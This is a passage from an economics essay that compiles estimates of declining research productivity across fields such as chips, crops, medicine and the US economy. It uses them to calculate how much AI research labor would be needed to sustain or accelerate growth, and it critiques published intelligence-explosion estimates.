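| Research effort doubles | 63% | 74% | 81% |

If only research matters, doubling it makes the final cost about half what it would otherwise have been. If research and production each explain half of the decline in cost, the final cost is 28% lower. If only production matters, the extra research has no effect. The 28% figure may be slightly too low, because a cheaper product sells better and the added production lowers its cost further.

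The evidence from solar panels and batteries favors the right-hand side of the table. Lafond and colleagues cite findings by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee that technologies can improve significantly before companies have produced much of them, which favors the same side. The wartime data favor the middle of the table, at least for products with a settled design.

How far AI research could lower costs without more production also depends on why production lowered them in the past. Kavlak and colleagues attribute a large share of the decline in solar costs to policies that expanded the market, partly because sales encouraged private research. If AI made research much cheaper, companies could do that research without waiting for the sales. But to gain economies of scale, they would still have to build larger factories and find customers for the output.

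## How far the estimates spread and why

Estimates of β range from 0.2 for computer chips to about 7 for corn, apart from one negative value for cotton. The yearly decline in research productivity, h, varies much less and is mostly between 3% and 10% in the US data. Most of the figures below come from Bloom and colleagues. Where a row has two values, they are in the same order as the research measures.

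| Field and period | Output measure | Research effort | h, per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | TFP | Intellectual property spending | 5.1% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | Chip and equipment firms | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Semiconductor industry, 1975–2011 | TFP | Narrowest; broadest count | 3.2%; 6.1% | about 0.2; 0.4 |
| US farms, 1970–2007 | TFP | US farm research | 3.7% | 2.2 |
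| US farms, 1980–2010 | TFP | World farm research | 5.5% | 3.3 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | Seeds; with crop protection | 9.9%; 6.2% | 7.2; 4.5 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | Seeds; with crop protection | 7.3%; 4.4% | 6.3; 3.8 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | Seeds; with crop protection | 6.1%; 3.3% | 6.8; 3.7 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | Seeds; with crop protection | 3.4%; −1.3% | 2.5; −0.9 |
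| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Approvals | Industry spending | 3.5% | – |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | Trials; publications | 5.1%; 0.6% | – |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | Trials; publications | 10.1%; 6.8% | – |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | Trials; publications | 7.2%; 3.7% | – |
| Listed US firms, three decades | Sales | Firms' spending | 11.1% | 1.1 |
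| Listed US firms, three decades | Market value | Firms' spending | 9.2% | 0.9 |
| Listed US firms, three decades | Employment | Firms' spending | 14.5% | 1.8 |
| Listed US firms, three decades | Sales per worker | Firms' spending | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| US manufacturers, 1982–2012 | Sales | Spending; number of scientists | 7.8%; 6.0% | – |
| German firms, 1992–2017 | Sales | Firms' spending | 7.8% | – |
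| Chinese firms, 2001–2019 | Sales | Firms' spending | 27.3% | – |
| Japanese manufacturing, 1995–2018 | TFP | Industry spending | 5.9% | 3.7 |

There is no β for medicine, because its output is not a growth rate, or for three of the company studies, because they do not report how fast output grew. The software estimates came from a different method, which gives λ/β. If λ is 1, they correspond to a β of about 1.2 for chess and 0.3 to 0.9 for the other kinds of software.

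### Which values of β are comparable

β depends on the units of progress. Engineers could track chips by how finely they can print lines on them, instead of by how many transistors fit in a given area. Lines half as wide allow four times as many transistors. With A for density and B for fineness,

B = A^(1/2)

so B grows half as fast as A, at 17.5% a year instead of 35%. Research productivity is then half as high in every year, but it still falls by 6.8% a year. β doubles:

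- Density: 6.8 / 35 = 0.19
- Fineness: 6.8 / 17.5 = 0.39

More generally, if B = A^k, the β for B is the β for A divided by k, while h and the forecasts for a given chip stay the same. Research productivity falls by about 12% by the next generation, whether engineers describe that generation as twice as dense or as having lines 1.41 times finer.

β is 37 times as high for corn as for chips, but this ratio means little because 1% more transistors and 1% more corn are not the same amount of progress. If the usefulness of chips had grown by only 2% a year, their β would be 3.4, the same as for the whole economy.

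Comparisons make more sense between fields with the same output measure. Corn, soybeans and wheat have similar values of β when the same kinds of research are counted. With TFP as the output measure, β is 0.2 to 0.4 in semiconductors, 2.2 to 3.3 in farming and 3.4 in the US economy. Semiconductors still have by far the lowest β, so that low value is not just a result of counting transistors.

Any two fields can be compared by h, but h measures only how fast research effort must grow to maintain a field's past rate of progress. By this measure, chips (6.8%) and soybeans (7.3% for seed research) are similar.

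### Where the spread comes from

β is h divided by output growth. Corn's β is 37 times that of chips because transistor counts grew about 25 times as fast as corn yields and corn's h was 1.5 times as high. Most of the range in β therefore comes from differences in output growth, which partly reflect the choice of units.

Changing one thing at a time gives a rough idea of how much each source matters:

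| What changes | Example | h, per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research counted | Corn: seeds only → with crop protection | 9.9% → 6.2% | 7.2 → 4.5 |
| Research counted | All cancers: trials → publications | 5.1% → 0.6% | – |
| Output measure | Listed firms: employment → sales per worker | 14.5% → 4.5% | 1.8 → 1.1 |
| Period | US economy: since the 1930s → since the 1980s | 5.1% → 2.4% | – |
| Deflator | Corn: graduates' income → GDP per person | 9.9% → 8.7% | 7.2 → 6.3 |
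| Field | TFP: US economy → semiconductors | 5.1% → 5.6% | 3.4 → 0.3–0.4 |

The estimate of h depends most on which research and output are counted, and only slightly on the deflator. Counting different research or output can change h within one field by as much as h differs between most fields. The estimate of β depends most on the field. Moving from the whole economy to semiconductors reduces β to about a ninth, while the other changes in the table lower it by less than half.

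Which research is counted can matter even more than the table suggests. In a review for the OECD, Clancy gives a simplified example in which US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008. Corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year, so their growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%. Corn's β is therefore about 1 if all farm research is counted, compared with 4.5 if only research on seeds and crop protection is counted and 7.2 if only research on seeds is.

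Estimates for chips are more stable. Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016) describes an early draft that put the rise in research effort at 25-fold instead of 18-fold, which would raise β only to about 0.21. To leave out spending on chip design, the blog Nintil rechecked the chip data using only the manufacturer TSMC and its equipment suppliers. These companies' research effort rose 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil equates this with the 8-fold rise in the narrow estimate, but that rise took 43 years. An 8-fold rise in 20 years is growth of about 10.5% a year, which gives a β of 0.3. That may be too high, because TSMC was probably taking on a growing share of the industry's research, as Intel did earlier.

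Whether research appears to have made progress can depend on how output is measured. In Iowa, a corn plant produced about as much grain in 2020 as in 1963, according to What's New Under the Sun. Yields per acre more than doubled because farmers grew more than twice as many plants on each acre. If output were measured by grain per plant, decades of research would appear to have achieved almost nothing. Fort and colleagues find that research productivity rose when output is measured by patents.

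Bloom and colleagues argue that no plausible error in measuring output could overturn their main conclusion. Research effort doubled every 10 to 15 years in most of their cases, so constant research productivity would require output growth to double just as often. If statisticians missed one percentage point of growth every year, correcting the error would hardly change h, but it would change β more. The β for corn would fall from 5.7 to 3.3, using the method that divides effort growth by output growth.

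The choice of period affects estimates most where progress came in waves. Research productivity for new drugs fell by about 6.5% a year up to 2007, but by 3.5% a year if the period runs to 2014.

### Do the case studies measure ideas?

Guzey and colleagues object that the definition of an idea changes from field to field. Crop yields and life expectancy have both grown roughly linearly, but an idea is defined as a percentage gain for crops and as a fixed number of years of life for medicine. They argue that choosing a definition to fit past progress guarantees a constant output of ideas, so measured research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 paper, also asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

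The rate of progress does affect the results, though. For corn, research productivity fell by more than effort rose, because yield growth slowed.

The choice between percentage and fixed gains matters less than it seems, because β gives the result under either definition. If ideas are fixed gains, then, as with patents, ideas per researcher rise when β is below 1 and fall when it is above 1. Switching to fixed gains reverses the conclusion for chips and for firms' market value (β = 0.9), but not for corn, soybeans, wheat, farm productivity or the US economy.

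Guzey and colleagues illustrate their objection with invented figures for wheat. A constant number of researchers raises yields by 3% a year at first and by 2% a year 40 years later. Research productivity falls by a third in percentage terms but rises by 80% in bushels. Those figures imply a β of about 0.4. The actual estimates of β for wheat are 3.7 and 6.8, so research productivity fell in bushels too.

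They also show that the cancer results depend on how ideas are defined. Research productivity falls 1.9-fold if ideas are percentage gains in life expectancy, but rises 1.2-fold if life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas. They prefer the logarithm because the risk of death rises steeply with age, so each extra year of life should take more ideas than the last. But this only builds the growing difficulty into the definition, since each extra year still takes more research.

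Bloom and colleagues reply that linear growth strengthens their case, because if research has to grow exponentially just to keep progress linear, exponential progress is certainly getting harder. They also ask whether anyone believes that the same number of equally able researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005.

According to Clancy's review, the two sides mostly agree on the data. Constant percentage progress has generally taken more and more research, with few exceptions, several of which ended at least a decade ago. The two sides disagree about whether percentage progress is the right measure and why it now takes more research. There may be fewer easy improvements left to find, or research institutions may have become worse, for example because scientists are older or companies do less basic research.

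A shift towards other goals is unlikely to explain the whole decline. What's New Under the Sun calculates that for such a shift to do so, the share of corn research aimed at raising yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%.

### Are well-documented fields typical?

Economists can calculate β only where someone has recorded both progress and research spending for decades, so the estimates lean toward established technologies. Bloom and colleagues also considered the internal combustion engine, aircraft speed, the price of light, solar panel efficiency and the cost of sequencing a human genome. They dropped all five because they could not measure the research that went into them.

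Leaving out these fields could bias the range in either direction. Bloom and colleagues suggest that aircraft speed may have improved slowly because its β is high. Between 1980 and 2012, the efficiency of solar panels rose by about 2% a year while their cost fell by about 10% a year, so the same research effort would give a β about five times as high for efficiency as for cost.

New fields might also start with increasing returns. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, and a study of a young technology could cover only that early phase. But machine learning, a much younger field than corn breeding, already shows diminishing returns. In a 2020 thesis described in What's New Under the Sun, Tamay Besiroglu counted the people publishing machine learning papers and compared their numbers with progress on standard tests, including 56 for computer vision. The number of vision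 researchers rose about tenfold, but progress did not speed up. Results were similar for language processing.

Some evidence covers science as a whole. In Clancy's review, the share of Nobel Prizes in the sciences for work published in the previous 20 years fell from nearly 90% before the 1970s to about 50%. The number of exceptional scientists per head of population rose from 1750 to about 1950 and has fallen since. These measures have their own problems, because recognition takes time and teams now do much of the work that individuals once did. They don't provide an estimate of β, but they make it less likely that declining research productivity is limited to a few old technologies.

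### From single fields to the whole economy

The national β is not a simple average of the β values for individual fields. If research effort grows at the same rate in every field and λ is 1, each field grows at g_S / β. With w for a field's share of national output, adding up the fields gives

1 / β (national) = sum of w / β (field)

Suppose two fields each produce half of output, with β values of 0.5 and 5. If effort grows by 5% a year in both, productivity grows by 10% a year in the first and 1% in the second. The economy's productivity then grows by 5.5% a year, so the national β is 5 / 5.5, or about 0.9, compared with a simple average of 2.75.

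The national β can change even if neither field's β does. If effort grows by 7% a year in the easier field and 3% in the harder one, productivity grows by 7.3% and the national β falls to about 0.7. This cannot continue forever, because nearly all researchers would eventually work in the easier field, and its effort could then grow no faster than total effort.

Spending can have the opposite effect. A field that improves quickly becomes cheap, so its share of output may shrink. If the easier field falls to 10% of output, productivity growth drops to 1.9% and the national β rises to 2.6. Dietrich Vollrath, whom Clancy cites, finds that a shift in consumer spending towards services explains part of the slowdown in US TFP growth since 2000. This may help explain why β is so low for chips when it is above 3 for the whole economy.

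New fields also make it harder to combine the field-level estimates. Guzey and colleagues point out that an economist a century or two ago would have had to study gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and could not have foreseen the transistor. But national research productivity fell 41-fold over seven decades. It would have fallen and recovered in cycles if research on each new technology had started out as productive as research on the last one had.

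That argument relies on TFP, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16%. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Talented people have also moved to companies such as Google, whose free services add little to measured output.

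These examples give good reason to distrust TFP over a decade or in a single country, but the long US decline is harder to attribute to mismeasurement. Suppose that by the 2000s half of all research went into products whose benefits TFP misses completely, and that none did in the 1930s. Research productivity in the other half would still have fallen about 20-fold, and β would be 2.8 instead of 3.4. For research productivity to have stayed constant, TFP would have to miss the results of about 98% of research.

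## How much AI research labor the estimates imply

For US productivity to keep growing at its past rate for another 20 years, research effort must rise to nearly three times today's level. To fit a century of that growth into ten years, effort must rise to about 1,600 times today's level. Both multiples are calculated from h, the yearly decline in research productivity. AI could supply the extra effort, measured in human-researcher equivalents. One equivalent is the amount of AI work that adds as much to research as an average researcher does today.

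### Holding the pace and raising it

To hold growth at its past rate, research effort has to grow as fast as research productivity falls. After T years, it must have risen by a factor of

e^(h × T)

To make progress k times as fast, effort must first jump, by a factor of k if λ is 1 and by k^(1/λ) in general. It must then grow k times as fast as before, because technology now uses up the easier improvements k times as quickly. After T years, the total rise is

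k^(1/λ) × e^(h × k × T)

To fit a century of progress into ten years, k and T are both 10. If h is 5.1% and λ is 1, US research effort would have to rise tenfold immediately, then grow by 51% a year (continuously compounded), ending at 10 × e^5.1, or about 1,640 times its starting level. With the 5.3% decline in Bloom and colleagues' summary table, it would end at about 2,000 times its starting level.

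The table uses λ = 1. AI's share is calculated with the number of human researchers held fixed, so it equals 1 − 1/multiplier.

| Field | h, per year | Effort after 20 years of steady growth | AI's share of that effort | Final effort for a century in ten years | Average effort over those ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 5.1% | 2.8 times | 64% | 1,600 times | 320 times |
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 3.9 | 74% | 9,000 | 1,300 |
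| US farm productivity | 3.7% | 2.1 | 52% | 400 | 110 |
| Corn, seed research only | 9.9% | 7.2 | 86% | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 6.2% | 3.5 | 71% | 4,900 | 790 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 7.3% | 4.3 | 77% | 15,000 | 2,000 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 6.1% | 3.4 | 70% | 4,500 | 730 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 3.4% | 2.0 | 49% | 300 | 85 |
| New drugs | 3.5% | 2.0 | 50% | 330 | 92 |

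Steady growth would require fairly little research from AI. If the human research workforce kept growing at its historical 4.3% a year, it would reach 2.4 times its present size in 20 years, and AI would have to supply only about 15% of US research effort. In the century case, AI would do more than 99% of the research in every field in the table.

These multipliers apply to a field that is still growing at its average past rate, but some fields have slowed. Corn yield growth had fallen to about 0.9% a year by 2009, so returning to the average of 1.4% would first take about 1.5 times as much effort. If transistor density is the right measure for chips, progress has slowed from 35% to 7% a year, and returning to the old pace would take five times as much effort before the 20 years began.

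### Final effort and total effort

With λ = 1, the level a technology reaches depends only on the total amount of research to date, as the section on agriculture showed. A century of US productivity growth therefore takes about 3,200 times the research done in one year today, whether the work is spread over 100 years or ten. Over ten years, effort would average 320 times today's level and reach 1,640 times only at the end.

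The final level of effort required depends on its timing. If US effort jumped to 320 times today's level and stayed there, it would produce the same century of progress, but more than half of that progress would come in the first year. If effort instead grew at a constant rate from its present level, it would have to reach about 2,500 times that level by the end, and nearly three quarters of the progress would come in the last five years.

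Smaller accelerations take much less research effort. Growing 1.5 times as fast as in the past for 20 years takes 6.9 times today's effort by the end, and growing twice as fast takes 15 times. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, would call even a doubling of growth from 2% to 4% transformational. Their model follows Romer in setting β to zero, so doubling scientists' productivity would permanently double growth. With the US value of h, the effect on growth would fade.

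### Which assumptions matter most

Because h is in the exponent, small differences between estimates of h lead to large differences in the results. Changing h by one percentage point changes the 20-year figure by a factor of 1.2 and the 100-year figure by a factor of 2.7. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Example | h, per year | Final effort for a century in ten years |
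|---|---|---|---|
| Deflator | US economy: graduates' income → 1 point faster | 5.1% → 4.1% | 1,600 → 600 |
| Deflator | Corn: graduates' income → GDP per person | 9.9% → 8.7% | 200,000 → 60,000 |
| Research counted | Corn: seeds only → with crop protection | 9.9% → 6.2% | 200,000 → 4,900 |
| Research counted | Chips: broad, conglomerates halved → narrow | 7.6% → 4.8% | 20,000 → 1,200 |
| Output measure | Chips: transistors → TFP | 6.8% → 5.6% | 9,000 → 2,700 |
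| Output measure | Listed firms: employment → sales per worker | 14.5% → 4.5% | 20 million → 900 |
| Period | US economy: since the 1930s → since the 1980s | 5.1% → 2.4% | 1,600 → 110 |
| Duplication | US economy: λ = 1 → λ = ¾ | 5.1% | 1,600 → 3,500 |

The choice of deflator has little effect on h but matters more here. Using the declines that Bloom and colleagues report with their alternative deflators cuts the century figure for the US economy by half or more. There is also a reason specific to AI to prefer the faster-growing deflator. That deflator roughly corrects for the fall in average ability as more people are recruited, and copies of an AI system do not become less able as their number grows.

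For cotton, including crop protection makes h negative. The formula then implies that yields could keep growing for 20 years while research effort shrank by 23%, which is a good reason not to use that estimate.

In medicine, the estimates vary widely with the measure of research used. Agrawal and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's prediction that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The mild case is 50 years of progress in ten, and the strong case is 100 years in five. Measuring cancer research by the number of clinical trials implies that final effort must rise 64-fold in the mild case and 3,300-fold in the strong one. Counting all publications instead implies increases of 7-fold and 36-fold. We can't determine from these data whether the prediction requires a large increase in research or an extremely large one.

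The duplication parameter, λ, works differently from the rest. A λ of three quarters raises the initial jump for tenfold progress from 10 to 22 times today's effort, and a λ of one half raises it to 100. After the jump, effort must grow each year by

k × (β/λ) × g_A

Steady past growth fixes the ratio β/λ, as explained in the first section, so re-estimating β along with λ leaves this rate unchanged and increases only the jump. Lowering λ to three quarters while keeping the old β would wrongly put the US figure at 19,000 instead of 3,500.

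The cancellation is not quite exact for the United States because growth slowed. At λ = ¾, Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β falls from 3.1 to 2.4, slightly less than in proportion to λ. This raises the required growth of effort at normal speed from 5.1% to about 5.3% a year, and the century figure from 3,500 to about 4,200.

### A published estimate for a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use this kind of calculation to argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They take λ as 0.75 and β as 2.4, both from Bloom and colleagues, and assume that research effort has grown by 4% a year. Normal TFP growth is then 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, and a century of it raises TFP about 3.5-fold.

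They calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 620-fold, with an initial 21.5-fold jump followed by ten years of 40% annual growth. But ten years of 40% growth gives a factor of 29, while a century of 4% growth gives 50. Their figure therefore covers only about 86 years of progress, and the full century takes about 1,090 times today's effort. They also describe the requirement as roughly one doubling a year from today's level. By their equation, ten doublings bring about 81 years of progress, and a full century on that path needs a 2,700-fold rise.

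The corrections hardly affect their conclusion, because they expect far more AI research than either figure requires. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two scenarios for the decade after AI matches the total research contribution of humans. In the conservative one, the computing power for training AI stops growing, software becomes 10,000 times as efficient, and the computing power for running AI grows 1,000-fold. AI research effort rises 10-million-fold, or about fivefold a year. In the aggressive one, it grows 25-fold a year. (A later passage puts the low end at ten-billion-fold, which does not match the conservative scenario.)

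With the same λ, other estimates of h give final multipliers of about 650 for cotton, 3,500 for the US economy, 19,000 for chips and 430,000 for corn seed. All are well below ten million, so the choice between published values of β does not determine whether the argument allows a century of progress in a decade. The argument is weaker in assuming that AI research would grow that much and that AI labor could replace everything else that goes into research.

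MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that λ may be closer to 1 for AI, citing Ekerdt and Wu's finding that recent human recruits are less able. That finding fits more naturally in h than in λ, since Ekerdt and Wu used it to lower β. Accounting for a 1.2% annual decline in ability would reduce the US requirement about threefold, while raising λ from three quarters to 1 would reduce it about twofold. With either adjustment, AI systems could still duplicate work in another way, since copies of one system may be unusually likely to think of the same experiment.

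### Does research get harder with progress or with time?

All the century figures so far assume that research productivity falls because technology advances. If it instead falls with time, a faster decade requires far less research labor, because productivity would decline by only ten years' worth. The requirement would then be k^(1/λ) × e^(h × T).

| Field | Productivity falls with progress | Productivity falls with calendar time |
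|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1,600 times | 17 times |
| Computer chips | 9,000 | 20 |
| Corn, seed research only | 200,000 | 27 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 300 | 14 |

This assumption changes the US figure more than any other, but it doesn't affect the 20-year figures for steady growth. For the same reason, the historical data provide little evidence about it. A field that improves by a constant percentage each year is always further along at a later date, so either explanation fits the data.

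Because h mostly reflects how fast research budgets grew, fields with similar budget growth would have similar values of h even if progress caused the whole decline. The similarity of h across fields is therefore weak evidence that calendar time caused it.

Fields that stopped growing steadily should provide a better test, but the available cases do not settle the question. For Japanese manufacturing, the idea production function with a β of 3 came close to predicting the slowdown in TFP growth by the 2010s, but a decline of 5.1% a year from the passing of time alone predicts almost exactly the same slowdown. For chips, the two versions would have predicted growth of 20% and 17% a year by 2025 if research effort had frozen in 2014, but density grew by only about 7%.

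The decline in research productivity probably has a mixture of causes, some tied to progress and others to time. Researchers cannot repeat discoveries they have already made, so this part of the decline follows progress, as in Kortum's model of random draws. Heavier regulation, older scientists and more bureaucratic companies depend at least partly on time. So does the evolution of pests that attack crops, since ten years of faster research would bring only ten years of new pests. If half of the US decline came from progress and half from time, making a century of progress in a decade would take about 165 times today's effort.

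There is also an effect in the other direction, because past progress in each field depended on outside help, such as the better computers engineers now use to design chips. If one field ran ten times as fast while the others kept their usual pace, it would get only a tenth as much outside help for each step forward, and its research would get harder more quickly than h implies. This matters less if AI speeds up all fields together.

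### Extending the curve far beyond the data

The idea production function has two power laws, one for the level of technology and one for the number of researchers. Economists fitted both to periods when research effort grew by a few percent a year, whereas making a century of progress in a decade would require effort to jump tenfold at the start and then keep growing.

The level of technology required for the whole economy is not far outside past experience. US TFP about tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, and another century at the same pace would multiply it by 4.5. Corn yields would have to rise about fourfold, from roughly 150 bushels an acre to 600. For chips, however, a century at 35% a year is 50 doublings, which would take a processor from several billion transistors to about 10^25, as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of silicon. The 9,000-fold figure assumes that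 chips can keep improving this way, so it is not a realistic estimate of what AI researchers could do for transistor counts.

The power law for researchers is just as uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an alternative, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which researchers do the tasks that many people can share first. As their number grows, progress depends more and more on experiments that have to follow one another. Growth then rises only with the logarithm of effort:

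g_A = θ × ln(S)

They leave out β and choose the units of S so that, as in their main model, 1% more researchers would raise progress by 0.75% today. Raising research effort 10-million-fold then increases TFP growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times its present rate. Reaching ten times the present rate takes about 160,000 times today's effort, compared with 21.5 times under the power law.

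The two formulas give similar results for small changes but differ by a factor of more than 7,000 for a large one. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the logarithmic version no longer makes a clear case for a century of technological progress in a decade, especially once research getting harder as technology advances is taken into account. The closest historical case to a sudden jump in research effort is the rapid expansion of research at Chinese companies. Research productivity at those companies fell steeply. The fall had too many possible causes to be good evidence about λ, but it does not support the idea that a field can easily absorb such a jump.

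### Research also needs equipment and experiments

An "effective researcher" includes a share of the laboratory, so a 1,640-fold rise means 1,640 times as much equipment and labor. AI could multiply the amount of thinking without adding microscopes, test fields or patients.

To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into cognitive labor, C, and physical inputs, P, which cover physical labor and equipment:

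S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

Labor's share of US research spending is 0.7, so if physical inputs do not grow, the required rise in cognitive labor is the original multiplier raised to the power of 1/0.7. Their corrected figure of 1,090 becomes about 22,000, while their original 620 becomes about 10,000, which is the rise they allow for. With λ = 1, the requirement becomes 39,000 times for the US economy, 440,000 for chips and 37 million for corn seed. Corn would then need more than the conservative scenario provides. The 20-year figures change much less, from 2.8 to 4.3 for the US economy and from 3.9 to 7.0 for chips.

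US patent data put the elasticity of substitution between research labor and capital at 0.7 to 0.8, which suggests that extra labor cannot make up for every shortage of equipment. The formula still assumes that it can. If the elasticity is 0.75 and the weights remain 0.7 and 0.3, no amount of AI labor can raise effective research more than 37-fold while equipment stays fixed. For effective research in the US economy to reach 1,640 times today's level by the end of the decade, laboratories would need at least 44 times as much equipment, even with unlimited AI labor.

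MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers would get far more from each experiment. They could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing and analyzing the most useful experiments, reuse old data, and replace some physical tests with simulations. Companies would also have strong incentives to build more laboratories and, later, to run them with robots. These are good reasons to expect the historical elasticity to understate what AI could do. They are weakest for research that takes a fixed amount of time, such as a drug trial that measures survival over five years.

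They also argue that fast progress in a few fields can make up for slow progress in others, so a century of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine made none. This works if progress means the number of discoveries, but it is doubtful for TFP because, as they note in a footnote to the same essay, a sector may shrink as it becomes more productive.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

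Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, studies the same limits task by task. (Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, is not the Charles Jones who worked on the original estimates of β.) Research consists of many tasks, from choosing a question to running an experiment, and machines or people can do each one. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between machines and people to make as much progress as possible.

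The result depends on how badly a slow task holds back the rest. Jones's central case combines the tasks by a harmonic average, which gives most weight to the weakest. Computer scientists use the same rule, known as Amdahl's law, when one part of a program is much slower than the others. If AI becomes infinitely good at everything machines do, progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / [ρ × (1 − s)]²

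Here s is the share of research spending that goes to machines, about one third, and ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. With no further automation (ρ = 1), the limit is 2.25. It rises to 4 if AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, and to 225 if AI takes over 90%. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks, however intelligent the AI is. If AI takes over 80%, being about ten times as productive is enough for a tenfold speed-up.

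Benjamin Jones treats these as short-run figures and notes that the gains shrink later if progress makes research harder. Combining the formula with the effort multipliers shows how much they shrink. The last column below gives the minimum share of human research tasks that infinitely capable AI must take over, assuming fixed research budgets and λ = 1.

| Goal | Effective research needed | Human tasks AI must take over |
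|---|---|---|
| US economy, 20 more years at the past rate | 2.8 times | 10% |
| Any field, tenfold speed at first | 10 | 53% |
| Cotton, a century in ten years | 300 | 91% |
| US economy, a century in ten years | 1,640 | 96% |
| Computer chips, a century in ten years | 9,000 | 98% |
| Corn seed, a century in ten years | 200,000 | 99.7% |

So AI that automates half of research could start a tenfold acceleration but could not sustain it for a decade. Even the figures in the last column are optimistic, because they assume that telescopes, laboratory buildings and materials also become infinitely productive. If AI cannot make half of today's spending on these inputs more productive, automating all human tasks speeds up progress at most 36-fold. Any further acceleration would then require a much larger budget.

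The evidence for the harmonic average comes mainly from a study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who compared research teams whose members differed in ability. In the typical field, the weakest members held a team back about as much as a harmonic average implies. The study covered human teams, so it does not show that machines face the same limit. As a more direct example, Jones notes that a computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

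Slow tasks hold back a field, and slow fields in turn hold back national growth. Agrawal and colleagues report a calibrated model of gradual automation by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% above its earlier trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. The obstacles to turning ideas into growth that Fort and colleagues discuss would add to the delay.

### When research produces more researchers

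The multipliers treat AI labor as something that arrives from outside. Research on chips and software also makes AI itself cheaper, which supplies more AI researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, use the field estimates to work out when this loop would make growth accelerate without limit. In their model, the amount of AI labor is the product of software quality, the number of chips and the quality of each chip. Growth explodes if

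0.5 × f(general research) + f(production) + f(software research) + 5 × f(chip research) > 1

Each f is the share of an activity's tasks that AI does. The weights come largely from returns ratios. The weight of 5 for chips is 1 divided by Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2. For general research, 1 divided by 3.1 is 0.32, and dividing that by labor's 60% share of income, because growth also pays for more capital, gives about 0.5. The software weight of 1 is rounded from either 0.825, the value for computer chess, or about 1.3, the value for other programs. Whether automating software research is enough by itself depends on which of these two values is right.

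If AI does the same share of tasks in all four activities, the threshold is only 13%. Automating 20% of chip research would be enough on its own. Both results depend heavily on the low β for chips:

| β for chips | Weight on chip research | Chip research alone | All four activities equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (transistors per chip) | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.4 (semiconductor TFP, upper estimate) | 2.5 | 40% | 20% |
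| 1 (density since 2014, constant effort) | 1 | 100% | 29% |

This condition, unlike the effort multipliers, also depends on the units used to measure progress. The relevant quantity in the model is computing per chip, and transistor counts are only a proxy for it. If computing per chip grew half as fast as transistor counts, the weight on chip research would halve.

The value of β for general research matters much less as long as AI spreads evenly across fields. Using Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of 0.9 instead of 3.1 raises the weight of general research from 0.5 to about 1.9, but lowers the common threshold only from 13% to 11%. If only general research is automated, however, a β of 0.9 means that automating 54% of it could cause an explosion, whereas with a β of 3.1 even complete automation would not.

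Davidson and colleagues reach such low thresholds partly because their formula lets plentiful AI make up for scarce people. It defines effective research labor as human labor to the power 1 − f times AI labor to the power f. With f at 13%, a millionfold increase in AI labor raises effective labor sixfold, a billionfold increase raises it 15-fold, and there is no upper limit. Under Benjamin Jones's formula, which uses a harmonic average, AI that took over 13% of human research tasks could never speed up progress more than threefold at a fixed budget. Estimates of β can't show which formula is right, because the two differ on how far one kind of research work can replace another.
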